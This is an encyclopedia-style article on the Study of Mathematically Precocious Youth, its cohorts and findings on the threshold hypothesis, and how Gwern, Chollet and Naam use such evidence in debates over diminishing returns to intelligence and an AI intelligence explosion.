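# The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth and the returns to very high intelligence in superintelligence debates

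## The study and the question of returns to ability

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) is an American research project that has followed more than 5,000 people of high measured ability, most of them since they were about 12 or 13. People who argue about superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) sometimes cite SMPY's results when they dispute whether an agent that is far more intelligent than another can also achieve far more. They use evidence from humans because people are the only agents whose intelligence and life's work researchers have both recorded for decades.

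The debate is about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves for a given increase in its intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, conjectured in March 2026 that these returns become marginal. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. The economist Noah Smith quotes the comparison on his blog Noahpinion. The writer Gwern Branwen has cited SMPY for the opposing view, and disputes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that diminishing returns will keep AI weak.

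### Origins

In 1968 Julian Stanley, a specialist in mental measurement at Johns Hopkins University, met a 12-year-old named Joseph Bates. Bates was so far ahead of his class that his parents had arranged for him to take a university computing course, where he passed the time teaching graduate students a programming language. Clynes (2016), in *How to raise a genius*, describes how Stanley gave Bates a set of tests that included the SAT, a US college admission test for 16- to 18-year-olds. Bates scored well above the level for entry to Johns Hopkins. Stanley could not find a high school that would teach him advanced mathematics and science, so he persuaded a dean to admit Bates to the university at 13.

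Stanley founded SMPY on 1 September 1971 with an older study in mind. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman had begun to follow young people with high IQs. He had turned away William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won Nobel Prizes. Terman's IQ test was largely verbal, and Stanley suspected that a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified them. In March 1972 Stanley gave the mathematical part of the SAT to 450 children from the Baltimore area.

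At first Stanley planned only one follow-up, after high school. Camilla Benbow, who met him as a graduate student in 1976, proposed tracking the participants through their lives. She took charge when the project moved to Iowa State University in 1986 and began directing it with David Lubinski in 1991. They moved it to Vanderbilt University in 1998 and still run it. In *Study Updates* (Benbow and Lubinski, 2026), they told the participants from the 1970s to expect their next survey in January 2027.

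### The five cohorts

SMPY's participants belong to five cohorts, each with its own entry requirement. The details below come from Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006). SAT-M and SAT-V are the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, each with a top score of 800.

| Cohort | People | Years of selection | Age | Requirement | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
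| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–1974 | 12–13 | SAT-M of 390 or SAT-V of 370 | top 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–1979 | 12 | SAT-M of 500 or SAT-V of 430 | top 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–1983 | 12 | SAT-M of 700 or SAT-V of 630 | top 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–1997 | 12–14 | a score among the best 3% on part of an ordinary school test | top 3 in 100 |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | 23–25 | first or second year of a top US graduate programme in engineering, mathematics or science | none |

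The cohorts total 5,311 people and had very different entry cut-offs. Cohort 1, by far the largest, admitted children with 390 on SAT-M. Cohort 3, less than a tenth of the total, required 700 on SAT-M or 630 on SAT-V. This gap lets researchers study returns to ability by comparing ordinary members of the top 1% with the extreme. Popular accounts often apply the 700 cut-off to every cohort. Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50 year study teach us about giftedness* (2022) correctly limits it to a special group of several hundred, but Branwen's *SMPY Bibliography* presents Cohort 3's 1-in-10,000 level as the target of the study in general.

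None of the cohorts is a random sample of the country's able children. Cohort 1 came mainly from Maryland, Cohort 2 from the mid-Atlantic states and Cohort 4 from the Midwest, and only Cohort 3 was national. Lubinski and Benbow used Cohort 5, whose members had already reached leading graduate schools, to check whether a test at 12 finds the same kind of people.

### How above-level testing works

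An ordinary school test has questions suited to the average child in that school year. A very able 12-year-old and one who is even more able will both answer nearly all of them correctly, so both score at or near the maximum, called the test's ceiling. Their scores then don't show the difference in ability between them, though a test with harder questions would.

Above-level testing means giving children a test made for older students, so that the most able do not all reach the top score. In SMPY's searches, schools gave their usual achievement test, and seventh and eighth graders who scored in the top 3% could then choose to take the SAT, which was designed for students four or five years older. Their scores had been bunched in the top few points of the school test, but on the SAT they covered most of the scale and spread out as widely as those of high school students.

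Few of the children had studied algebra formally. Lubinski and Benbow argue that SAT-M therefore measures reasoning in these children more than it does in older students, who have learned the methods in class. This is plausible, although a child with a tutor or a mathematical parent would presumably have some advantage that has little to do with reasoning.

By high school, most of the top 1% scored close to the SAT's maximum, so the ceiling effect returned and the test no longer separated the able from the exceptionally able. Some members of Cohort 3 reached the maximum in early adolescence, so even above-level testing cannot rank everyone in that cohort.

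### From scores to ranks and IQs

"Top 1%" describes a child's rank among children of the same age. Cohort 1's cut-offs were the average scores of a random sample of high school girls, and roughly 1 child in 100 reaches them by 13. About 1 in 10,000 reaches 700 on SAT-M by that age. Each rank applies to a single ability. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) covers 320 members of Cohort 3, of whom 73 were markedly stronger on the verbal side. These 73 averaged 660 on SAT-V but 556 on SAT-M, which is very high for a 12-year-old but far below 700.

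The same researchers also converted SAT scores into IQs. Their unit was the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread in a population. Children in the talent searches averaged 430 on SAT-M and 370 on SAT-V. Lubinski and colleagues assumed that the sum of these, 800, marks the entry to the top 1% in general ability, which lies 2.32 standard deviations above the population average. They calculated that the summed scores of the test-takers had a standard deviation of 140.93 points. For a child with a summed score of S, the estimate is then:

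IQ = 100 + 16 × (2.32 + (S − 800) / 140.93)

The 16 is the standard deviation of their IQ scale. The 320 participants averaged 186 by this formula, or about 181 on the more common scale with a standard deviation of 15.

This average is probably much too high. If ability follows the bell curve used for IQ scales, the top 1 in 10,000 starts near 160 on the 16-point scale and averages about 163. Only about one person in 26 million would reach an IQ of 186. The error most likely comes from the figure of 140.93, which measures the spread among children already chosen from the top 3%. These children differ less from one another than children in general do, but the formula treats their spread as the standard deviation of the whole population.

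The children were clearly exceptional. When 108 of them took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, at about age 13, they averaged 29.0, against 21.7 for a sample of undergraduates. How far they were above other able people remains uncertain. Lubinski and Benbow write that more than a third of the whole ability range lies within the top 1%, since IQs there run from about 137 to beyond 200. That claim assumes that differences in IQ mean the same thing at the very top as they do elsewhere. Ranks cannot support it because they are ordinal, meaning that they put people in order without showing how large the gaps between them are.

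### A programme of help

Stanley wanted to help the children he found as well as study them. His principle was to teach students "only what they don't already know". SMPY ran fast-paced mathematics classes outside school hours. William George reported in a 1976 paper, summarised in the *SMPY Bibliography*, that the first two programmes covered four and a half years of precalculus mathematics in about 120 hours. In later summer courses, children who had scored 500 on either part of the SAT could absorb a full high school course in three weeks, and those who had scored 700 could absorb at least twice as much.

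SMPY also promoted academic acceleration, such as skipping grades or taking college courses early. By 1976, 131 of its participants had taken 277 college courses. Lubinski and colleagues found that 95% of their Cohort 3 sample had used some form of acceleration. About half had skipped a grade, 57% had taken college courses during high school, and 19% had entered college early. Most were satisfied with the pace, and most of the rest would have preferred to go faster. The children with the highest scores thus also had unusual schooling, which could account for some of what they later achieved.

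### The threshold hypothesis

Benbow and Lubinski have long presented their results as evidence against the threshold hypothesis, the claim that above some level, often put at an IQ of 120 or 130, more ability no longer predicts more achievement. They list the psychologists Jacob Getzels, Philip Jackson, Joseph Renzulli, Michael Howe and Howard Gardner among its supporters. Clynes adds the psychologist Anders Ericsson and the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who popularised the view that beyond about 120, practice matters much more than further ability. The hypothesis was also respectable among scientists. In 2005, 79 academics argued in a letter in the journal *Science* that there was little evidence that the very highest scorers on standardised tests had more successful scientific careers.

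The idea of an IQ threshold for creativity seems to have started as a misreading. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, trace it to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who held that a high IQ is almost necessary for creative thinking but does not guarantee it. If he was right, a graph of creativity against IQ would show a triangle of points, because people with low IQs would all score low on creativity while people with high IQs could score anywhere. Later writers turned this into the claim that creativity rises with IQ up to about 120 and is unrelated to IQ above that. Guilford looked for such a break and found none.

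Weiss and colleagues found no threshold either, in two samples of 456 and 438 people. However, they studied scores on creativity tests rather than careers or inventions, and *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (2026) still describes the evidence for a threshold in such scores as mixed. In *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, Wai and Brown (2021) see little consistent support for a threshold. They suggest that people like the idea because it implies that almost anyone could achieve eminence.

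Poor measurement can also make a threshold appear where none exists. Researchers have often split a sample at an IQ of 120 and compared the correlations on each side. The upper group is usually small, its members differ little from one another, and the test has few questions hard enough to separate them. Each of these problems weakens the correlation or makes it less reliable, even when the true relationship is unchanged. Outcomes that are too easy to reach also hide differences. If nearly everyone in the upper group has a college degree, counting degrees cannot reveal any advantage of the very top. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that a fair study needs many people from the top 1%, a test that separates them, achievements that few people reach, and decades of follow-up.

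SMPY meets these conditions better than most studies. Within the top 1%, participants who scored higher at 12 or 13 more often earned doctorates and patents. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) answer "No" when asked whether there is a level beyond which more ability does not matter. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* lists five papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified".

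### Plateaus, diminishing returns and increasing returns

Under the threshold hypothesis, achievement plateaus as ability rises, but the relationship could take other shapes. The invented figures below show the percentage of people who earn a patent in each of four groups at equally spaced levels of ability.

| Shape | Slope | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | zero above level 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
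| Diminishing returns | positive but falling | 4 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Constant returns | positive and steady | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Increasing returns | positive and rising | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

A researcher can refute a plateau by showing that, of two groups above the supposed threshold, the abler one has the better record. That finding is equally consistent with diminishing, constant or increasing returns.

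Chollet's ball is an example of diminishing returns with a limit. If the gains in the table keep halving, from 4 to 2 to 1 and so on, the percentage rises at every level but never reaches 12. Chollet could therefore be right even if a study found that the abler group did better in every comparison. Other curves with diminishing returns, such as the logarithm, rise without limit. Results at four levels don't determine the value at a fifth, so the claim that returns remain large far above the human range needs separate support.

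Choosing between the three rising shapes also requires a better measure of ability than detecting a plateau does, because stretching the ability scale can change how a curve bends but leaves a flat line flat. Suppose the share of people with patents rises by the same amount between IQs of 137 and 150 as between 150 and the average of Cohort 3. If that average is 163, as the bell curve implies, the two steps in IQ are equal and returns are constant. If it is 186, as Lubinski and colleagues estimated, the second step is nearly three times as long as the first, and the same patent data show diminishing returns.

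## Achievement within the top 1 percent and what explains it

### Tests for a plateau

Even within the top 1%, SMPY participants with higher test scores at 13 tended to achieve more as adults than those who barely qualified. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) divides over 2,300 participants into four equal groups by combined SAT-M and SAT-V score at 13 and compares their accomplishments more than 25 years later. The accomplishments are rare in the population: a doctorate (under 2% of people have one), a patent (1%), a refereed publication in science or literature (under 1% each) and an income in the top 5%. The top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to have them, and even the bottom quarter was far ahead of the population.

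The result also holds for mathematical scores alone. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow divided 1,975 participants from the 1970s into quarters by SAT-M score and compared them. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) report in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* that by about age 33, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 leading US universities. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) add in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve, while the balance between mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts their field.

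These comparisons rule out a plateau that starts at an IQ of 120 or 130, but they are weaker evidence against one that starts higher. If the success rates of the four quarters, from lowest to highest ability, were 10%, 15%, 20% and 20%, the top quarter would still have twice the rate of the bottom one, even though the top two quarters did equally well.

High scorers might also achieve more only because they stay in education longer and earn higher degrees. Park, Lubinski and Benbow tested this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) by grouping 1,586 participants by their highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the SAT-M score from age 13. Lubinski and Benbow note that similar results hold when researchers also control for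 the quality of the university.

### The top 1 in 10,000

Cohort 3 extends the comparison to much rarer scores. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 of its members to age 38. According to Vanderbilt University's *Scary Smart* (2014), 203 had earned a master's degree or higher, including 142 (44% of the 320) with doctorates.

One group of 320 could be a fluke, or could owe its success to something peculiar to SMPY. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, repeated the exercise with 259 people whom Duke University's Talent Identification Program had found with the same SAT cut-offs, and recorded what they had done by 40. Lubinski and Benbow set the two groups side by side:

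| Accomplishment | Duke, % | SMPY, % |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37 | 44 |
| Doctorate from a top-10 university | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| Tenure at any college or university | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 39 | 24 |
| Patent | 9 | 15 |

The Duke results confirm that people with such scores far exceed the population's rates, but it is less clear how far they exceed those of the rest of the top 1%. The statistician and SMPY participant Andrew Gelman discusses the record of Cohorts 1 and 2 at midlife in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015). Of those participants, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, compared with 4.3% of the Duke group. They were about ten years older than the Duke group and had had more time to earn tenure, so the comparison understates any advantage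 of the Duke group. Even so, the lead of the top 1 in 10,000 on this outcome may be modest.

Gelman also doubts some of the income data. The median for married men in his cohort was $150,000 and the top percentile only $400,000, which he finds hard to believe of a group with so many doctors and chief executives. He is less worried about the test itself, since children in the 1970s took the SAT without years of practice papers.

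### Three shapes from one set of doctorate rates

Doctorate rates show how much the shape of the returns depends on how researchers measure the outcome. In a post that a forum for parents of gifted children reproduced as *The talented 1 in 10,000* (2013), the physicist Steve Hsu gives rates of about 2% for the US population, 22% for the top 1% and 44% for the top 1 in 10,000.

If IQ follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1% averages about 140 and the top 1 in 10,000 about 159. From 100 to 140, the doctorate rate rises by 20 percentage points, or 0.5 per IQ point. From 140 to 159, it rises by 22 percentage points, or about 1.1 per IQ point, so by this measure the return per IQ point more than doubles.

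Statisticians often prefer odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Unlike rates, which cannot pass 100%, odds have no upper limit. The natural logarithm of the odds is −3.89 at a rate of 2%, −1.27 at 22% and −0.24 at 44%. Returns diminish on this scale, with a gain per IQ point of about 0.066 up to 140 and 0.053 above it.

On another reasonable measure, the returns to ability stay constant. Suppose that people earn a doctorate when the sum of their ability and many other influences clears a fixed bar, and that the other influences follow a bell curve. A group in which 2% earn doctorates would then average 2.05 standard deviations below the bar, compared with 0.77 for a group at 22% and 0.15 for a group at 44%.

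| Measure of the outcome | Gain per IQ point, 100 to 140 | Gain per IQ point, 140 to 159 | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.50 | 1.1 | increasing |
| Distance to the bar, in standard deviations | 0.032 | 0.032 | constant |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0.066 | 0.053 | diminishing |

The best measure depends on the question. A university estimating how many doctorates to expect from a group of children needs percentage points. Someone who wants to know how strongly ability affects the outcome relative to other influences might choose either of the other two. The gain above 140 is well above zero on all three measures, so these rates don't show a plateau on any of them.

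This rough calculation treats all members of a group as if they had the group's average IQ, but people with an IQ of exactly 100 earn doctorates at a lower rate than the population as a whole, because the ablest people raise the overall rate. Correcting for this would make the gains between 100 and 140 larger. Returns would still increase in percentage points, but the constant returns in the table would become slightly diminishing. Members of Cohort 3 also qualified on mathematical or verbal ability alone, so their average IQ of 159 is an approximation. Using the estimate by Lubinski and colleagues, about 181 on the same scale, reduces the gain above 140 from 1.1 to 0.54 percentage points per IQ point, hardly more than the gain below 140.

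The rates are also uncertain. The 44% matches the count of 142 doctorates among 320 people, but the 22% is Hsu's paraphrase, and SMPY's own figures are higher. Lubinski and colleagues reported in 2006 that 28% of men and 24% of women in the first two cohorts earned doctorates. Their survey of 380 members of Cohort 3 found a rate of about 52%, perhaps partly because successful people are more likely to answer surveys. Rates of 26% and 52% give the same three shapes as before. If the Duke group's 37% replaces the 52%, however, the increasing returns disappear, because the gain is 0.57 percentage points per IQ point above 140 and 0.60 below it.

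### Help as an alternative explanation

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel objects that the study cannot isolate the effect of ability, because SMPY's purpose was to intervene in the children's lives. In *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that the highest scorers probably received more of the staff's effort and attended more of the summer programmes. SMPY also sent the scores home, where parents could use them to press the local school for faster courses. Ambitious parents might have raised a child's score beforehand and pressed harder afterwards. Hoel cites the finding that 95% of the ablest cohort were accelerated, and he complains that later papers such as Kell's leave out SMPY's help.

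A high score at 13 predicts a doctorate or a patent whether the cause is the child's ability, the parents or a summer course, so his objection doesn't affect prediction. It does matter for claims about the returns to intelligence, which are causal: they concern how much more people would achieve if they were more intelligent and everything else stayed the same. Help could explain the pattern instead only if it raises achievement and the higher scorers received more of it.

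SMPY's researchers published evidence for both conditions. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2012), in *When Less Is More*, matched 363 participants who skipped a grade after joining the study with 657 who did not. They matched them exactly on sex and on grades already skipped, and approximately on test scores, interests and family background. The grade skippers were more likely to pursue advanced degrees in science and technology and to publish in those fields. They also published earlier and had more citations by age 50. The pattern was less consistent among women, who more often took degrees in medicine or law. The result suggests that acceleration helps, although the groups may have differed in traits that nobody measured, such as drive. The paper also states that other opportunities for acceleration grew from cohort to cohort, partly because the later cohorts were more able.

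Lubinski and Benbow also say education can raise creative output, and they describe acceleration as a dose that students can take in several forms. This makes Hoel's alternative more credible, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between high and very high scorers comes from help.

The comparison of people with the same degree partly answers the question. If help worked only by getting high scorers into graduate school, their lead should have vanished among people who all had doctorates, but it did not. Help could still have worked in other ways, since two people with the same doctorate may differ in how early they finished it, who taught them and how much they learned.

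Older data give a better reason to doubt that SMPY's help explains most of its participants' achievement. Project Talent, a survey of American high school students that began in 1960, offered no programme like SMPY's. Among 1,005 of its participants from the top 1%, 30% of the men later earned doctorates, slightly more than the 28% of men in SMPY's first two cohorts. SMPY's help therefore seems to have done little to raise the doctorate rate of ordinary members of the top 1%, at least among men. The women's rates were 5% in Project Talent and 24% in SMPY. This difference probably reflects wider opportunities for women in the 1970s and 1980s, and it shows that the returns to a given level of ability depend strongly on what a society lets people do.

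Help might have mattered more for Cohort 3, but its effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Even if 95% of Cohort 3 had accelerated and nobody in the older cohorts had, acceleration would have to slightly more than double a child's chance of a doctorate to raise the doctorate rate from 26% to 52%. Many members of the older cohorts took college courses early, so the necessary effect is larger still, unless Cohort 3 received much stronger forms of acceleration. Help probably explains some of the gap between the cohorts, but not all of it.

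In the late 1970s, SMPY gave spatial ability tests to 563 participants whom it had selected by SAT score. By age 48, 160 of them had patents or refereed publications. The two SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which kind of creative work these people had produced, and spatial ability accounted for a further 7.5%. Because spatial ability did not decide who entered the programme, favouritism towards high SAT scorers cannot easily explain this result. However, the result concerns the kind of work people did, so it only indirectly supports the claim that more ability leads to more achievement.

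Interests and career choices also matter a great deal. Among the graduate students of Cohort 5, 26.6% had patents in their mid-30s, against 14.5% of Cohort 3 and 19.0% of the Cohort 3 members who had qualified on SAT-M. The graduate students had already chosen fields in which people patent things. But almost all the incomes of $250,000 or more were in Cohort 3, where high incomes were common among business executives. Participants also differed widely in how many hours they worked. These differences show that ability is one influence among several, but they would create a link between test scores and achievement only if higher scorers also tended to work harder or choose more productive fields.

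### General samples, top earners and prodigies

Other researchers have avoided SMPY's problem by studying people who had not been selected or helped by a programme. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) analysed four representative studies with 48,558 participants in the United States and Britain. They tested whether a curve fitted the link between ability in youth and later outcomes better than a straight line. It hardly ever did, and the curved terms explained on average an extra 0.1% of the variation in outcomes. The researchers found no level above which more ability stopped helping.

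This makes it hard to attribute the general absence of a threshold to SMPY's intervention. But a random sample of 48,558 people contains only about 486 from the top 1% and about 5 from the top 1 in 10,000. A plateau that began at an IQ of 150 would barely affect the fitted line, so SMPY and Duke remain the better evidence for the extreme range.

In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked the scores of 59,000 Swedish men on a compulsory military test to their later earnings. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

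SMPY measures how much able children go on to achieve, whereas the Swedish study measures how able high earners are. Ability can pay well even if the highest earners are no more able than those just below them. Suppose that very able men are five times as likely as other men to reach a high pay bracket, and five times as likely to reach the highest one. Both brackets then contain the same proportion of very able men, and average ability is the same in each. An average ability one standard deviation above the mean is not surprising either, because the top 1% of earners would average 1.07 if ability and pay both followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.4. But under those assumptions average ability would keep rising with pay, and in Sweden it did not. Something else, such as luck, family connections or the choice of industry, must separate the highest earners from those just below them.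 For income, the Swedish data therefore count against the simple view that the most able people are the most successful.

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) raise a broader doubt about early promise in *Recent Discoveries on the Acquisition of the Highest Levels of Human Performance*, a review in *Science*. They concluded that, among scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, outstanding young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. In chess, nearly 90% of the world's top ten youth players and the later top ten adults were different people. Adults who reached world class had typically made slower progress early on and practised a wider range of disciplines.

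Most of this is compatible with SMPY's results, because even a strong predictor misses most top performers when it selects very few people. SMPY's top 1 in 10,000 earned patents at 15 times the population's rate. If those rates held nationwide, the group would include only about 1 in 670 patent holders. Similarly, if one in ten of the best young chess players later joined the adult top ten, their chances would be thousands of times better than an ordinary player's.

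The slow early progress of top adults is harder to interpret. People reach the top through different mixes of advantages, and those who started slowly must have had other advantages. Early speed can therefore be associated with weaker results among people already near the top, even if it improves a child's chance of getting there. In addition, Güllich and colleagues studied early performance, which depends heavily on training, whereas SMPY tested reasoning.

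## Gwern's use of the study against diminishing-returns arguments

### Chollet on people with an IQ of 170

SMPY's results bear most directly on a claim in François Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion would be a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI systems that design better AI systems. Chollet thinks this will not happen, and he bases part of his argument on human IQ. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), he accepts that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed than someone with an IQ of 70, but says the link does not hold at higher scores. He sees no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than a person with an IQ of 130. He notes that the physicist Richard Feynman reported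 an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, 124. He asks how many of the roughly 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or more will solve a problem even a tenth as significant as Watson's.

The famous scientists are weak evidence because moderately high IQs are far more common than extreme ones. Chollet's figure of 50,000 people with IQs above 170 fits a scale with a standard deviation of 16. On that scale, about 750 million people have IQs between 120 and 140, or 15,000 for each person above 170. Even if the people above 170 were a thousand times as likely to match Watson, the larger group would produce 15 times as many such scientists.

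Chollet also claims that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring proportional power over one's circumstances. In his view, the environment sets the limit, so a clever person raised in the jungle without language or tools would achieve very little. He expects that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably do no better than a smart person. Otherwise, he reasons, people with exceptional IQs would already be solving the major outstanding problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disputes the inference from people to machines.

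### Naam on hard problems

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam begins his argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* with the difficulty of designing a mind, which he suspects is at least as hard as simulating molecules. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, he writes, yet chemists still cannot exactly simulate molecules with more than a few electrons, because the computation required grows so steeply with the size of the molecule. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times as much computation for a molecule twice as large.

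To work through his example, suppose that a team of intelligence 1 has built an AI of intelligence 2, and that the effort of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. The AI can put in twice the team's effort, so it can design a mind √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. That mind can design one 19% more intelligent than itself, and the gains keep shrinking. An AI of intelligence I can design one of intelligence 2√I, so the series approaches 4.

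Gwern Branwen, who goes by his first name, objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this holds computing power fixed. An AI could acquire more computers. If effort is intelligence multiplied by computing power, and each AI has twice the computing power of its designer, the results are very different:

| Mind | Intelligence with fixed computing | Intelligence with doubling computing |
|---|---|---|
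| The human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 8 |
| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 16 |

The right-hand column resembles one of Naam's own examples. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, and the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant. Naam correctly presents this as the absence of an explosion, but steady doubling is much faster than the levelling-off in the left-hand column. The right-hand column does not prove that an explosion will happen, since computers cost money and take time to build.

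Even that column ends with an AI four times as intelligent as the team that built the first one. Gwern argues more generally that wherever the improvements stop, they will stop above the human level. An argument against an explosion therefore does not show that superintelligence would matter little.

Another of Gwern's objections no longer applies, because Naam has corrected the claim it addresses. Gwern quotes Naam's original post, which said the AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, and replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. The 70% comes from dividing by √2 instead of multiplying, and Naam's updated text correctly says the successor would be 40% more intelligent.

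Naam put the case more broadly in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky. He said that exponentially more computing power brings something like linear progress on NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and he saw a similar slowdown in the development of new drugs. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, offered an early rebuttal but thought nobody knew the relevant quantities well enough to settle the matter.

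People still make the diminishing-returns argument. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, restates his scepticism about self-improving AI, and Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, takes Naam to be saying that an explosion is not imminent. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same two possibilities for software: if the returns to AI software research are high enough, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and otherwise each takes longer. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, makes a simpler version of the argument, that the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn more. His column appeared after OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

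### What Gwern takes from SMPY

Many early SMPY papers appeared only in books that are long out of print. Gwern has collected the project's publications and put them online. In the introduction to his *SMPY Bibliography*, he lists what he considers the project's main findings, including the "disproof" of the threshold hypothesis.

"Disproof" is a fair word for a threshold at an IQ of 130, the level Chollet mentions. SMPY also contradicts his statement that the link between IQ and success breaks down around there, at least for doctorates, patents, publications and tenure. It does not quite test his comparison with an IQ of 170. Riot IQ's *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?* (2025) puts the start of the top 1 in 10,000 at an IQ of about 156. If ability follows the bell curve, only about 5 of the 320 members of Cohort 3 whom Kell and colleagues followed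 would reach 170, too few for a useful comparison. Chollet was also writing about impact on a field, and a patent or a tenured post is a weak sign of that, since SMPY's tables would count both Watson and a competent but forgotten biologist as successes.

The SMPY results don't refute Chollet's claim about proportional power. IQ only ranks people, so it is hard to say what "proportional" means, but one reasonable reading is that people with 1-in-10,000 ability should have achievements about that rare. Most of SMPY's participants did not. In the Cohort 3 sample, 85% had no patent, though about 1% of the population has one. High ability greatly improved participants' chances of achievement, but it gave few of them anything like exceptional power over the world.

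### The argument of "Complexity no Bar to AI"

SMPY plays only a small part in Gwern's main essay on the subject. Gwern wrote the essay in reply to Naam and to Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. He first reconstructs the argument he finds in both, which is that most useful tasks are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly greater rewards, and those have small long-term consequences, so AI will matter little. Gwern thinks each of these premises is questionable or false.

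Most of his objections do not concern human intelligence. Theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but a good approximation is often enough. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can also change the task, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots can always determine their position. Alongside Naam's example of protein folding, Gwern cites AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that learned to predict protein shapes without simulating every atom.

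Myhrvold had suggested that people working at the frontier of hard problems would not run out of work, at least for now, and he named chess and Go as AI's best achievements so far. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the same way that was supposed to protect mathematicians. AI has since disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Noahpinion describes as an 87-year-old open problem.

SMPY comes in when Gwern attacks the premise that slightly better performance brings only slightly greater rewards. His reasoning has four steps:

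1. In absolute terms, people differ little in intelligence. Their reaction times are similar, they can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, and researchers have trouble finding differences in brain scans.
2. These small differences matter greatly for who becomes rich, who becomes a criminal and who does cutting-edge research.
3. This remains true as high as anyone can reliably measure IQ. Gwern's support is a parenthesis that names SMPY and Duke's Talent Identification Program and gives no figures.
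4. An agent that solves problems only slightly better than people do could therefore have much larger effects.

The ordinary link between IQ and careers would support most of this argument without SMPY. SMPY adds an answer to critics who accept that small differences in IQ matter up to 130 but say they stop mattering above that. If those critics were right, the most intelligent people would already have most of the benefits that intelligence can bring, and a more intelligent machine would have little left to gain.

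Gwern grants that returns diminish. He observes that a cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a house mouse but does not seem eleven times better at anything. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as a cat. He assumes that each added neuron contributed less than the one before, but points out that humans still took control of the planet. He disagrees with Naam about how much a small further gain is worth.

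### Competition

Gwern's examples of valuable small edges mostly come from competition. A fraction of a second can decide a horse race. A logistics company whose profits are a few percent of revenue would gain a major advantage by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. An investor who beats the market by 1% a year can make a fortune with enough capital. That edge is worth $1 billion a year on a $100 billion fund, but very little on an ordinary person's savings.

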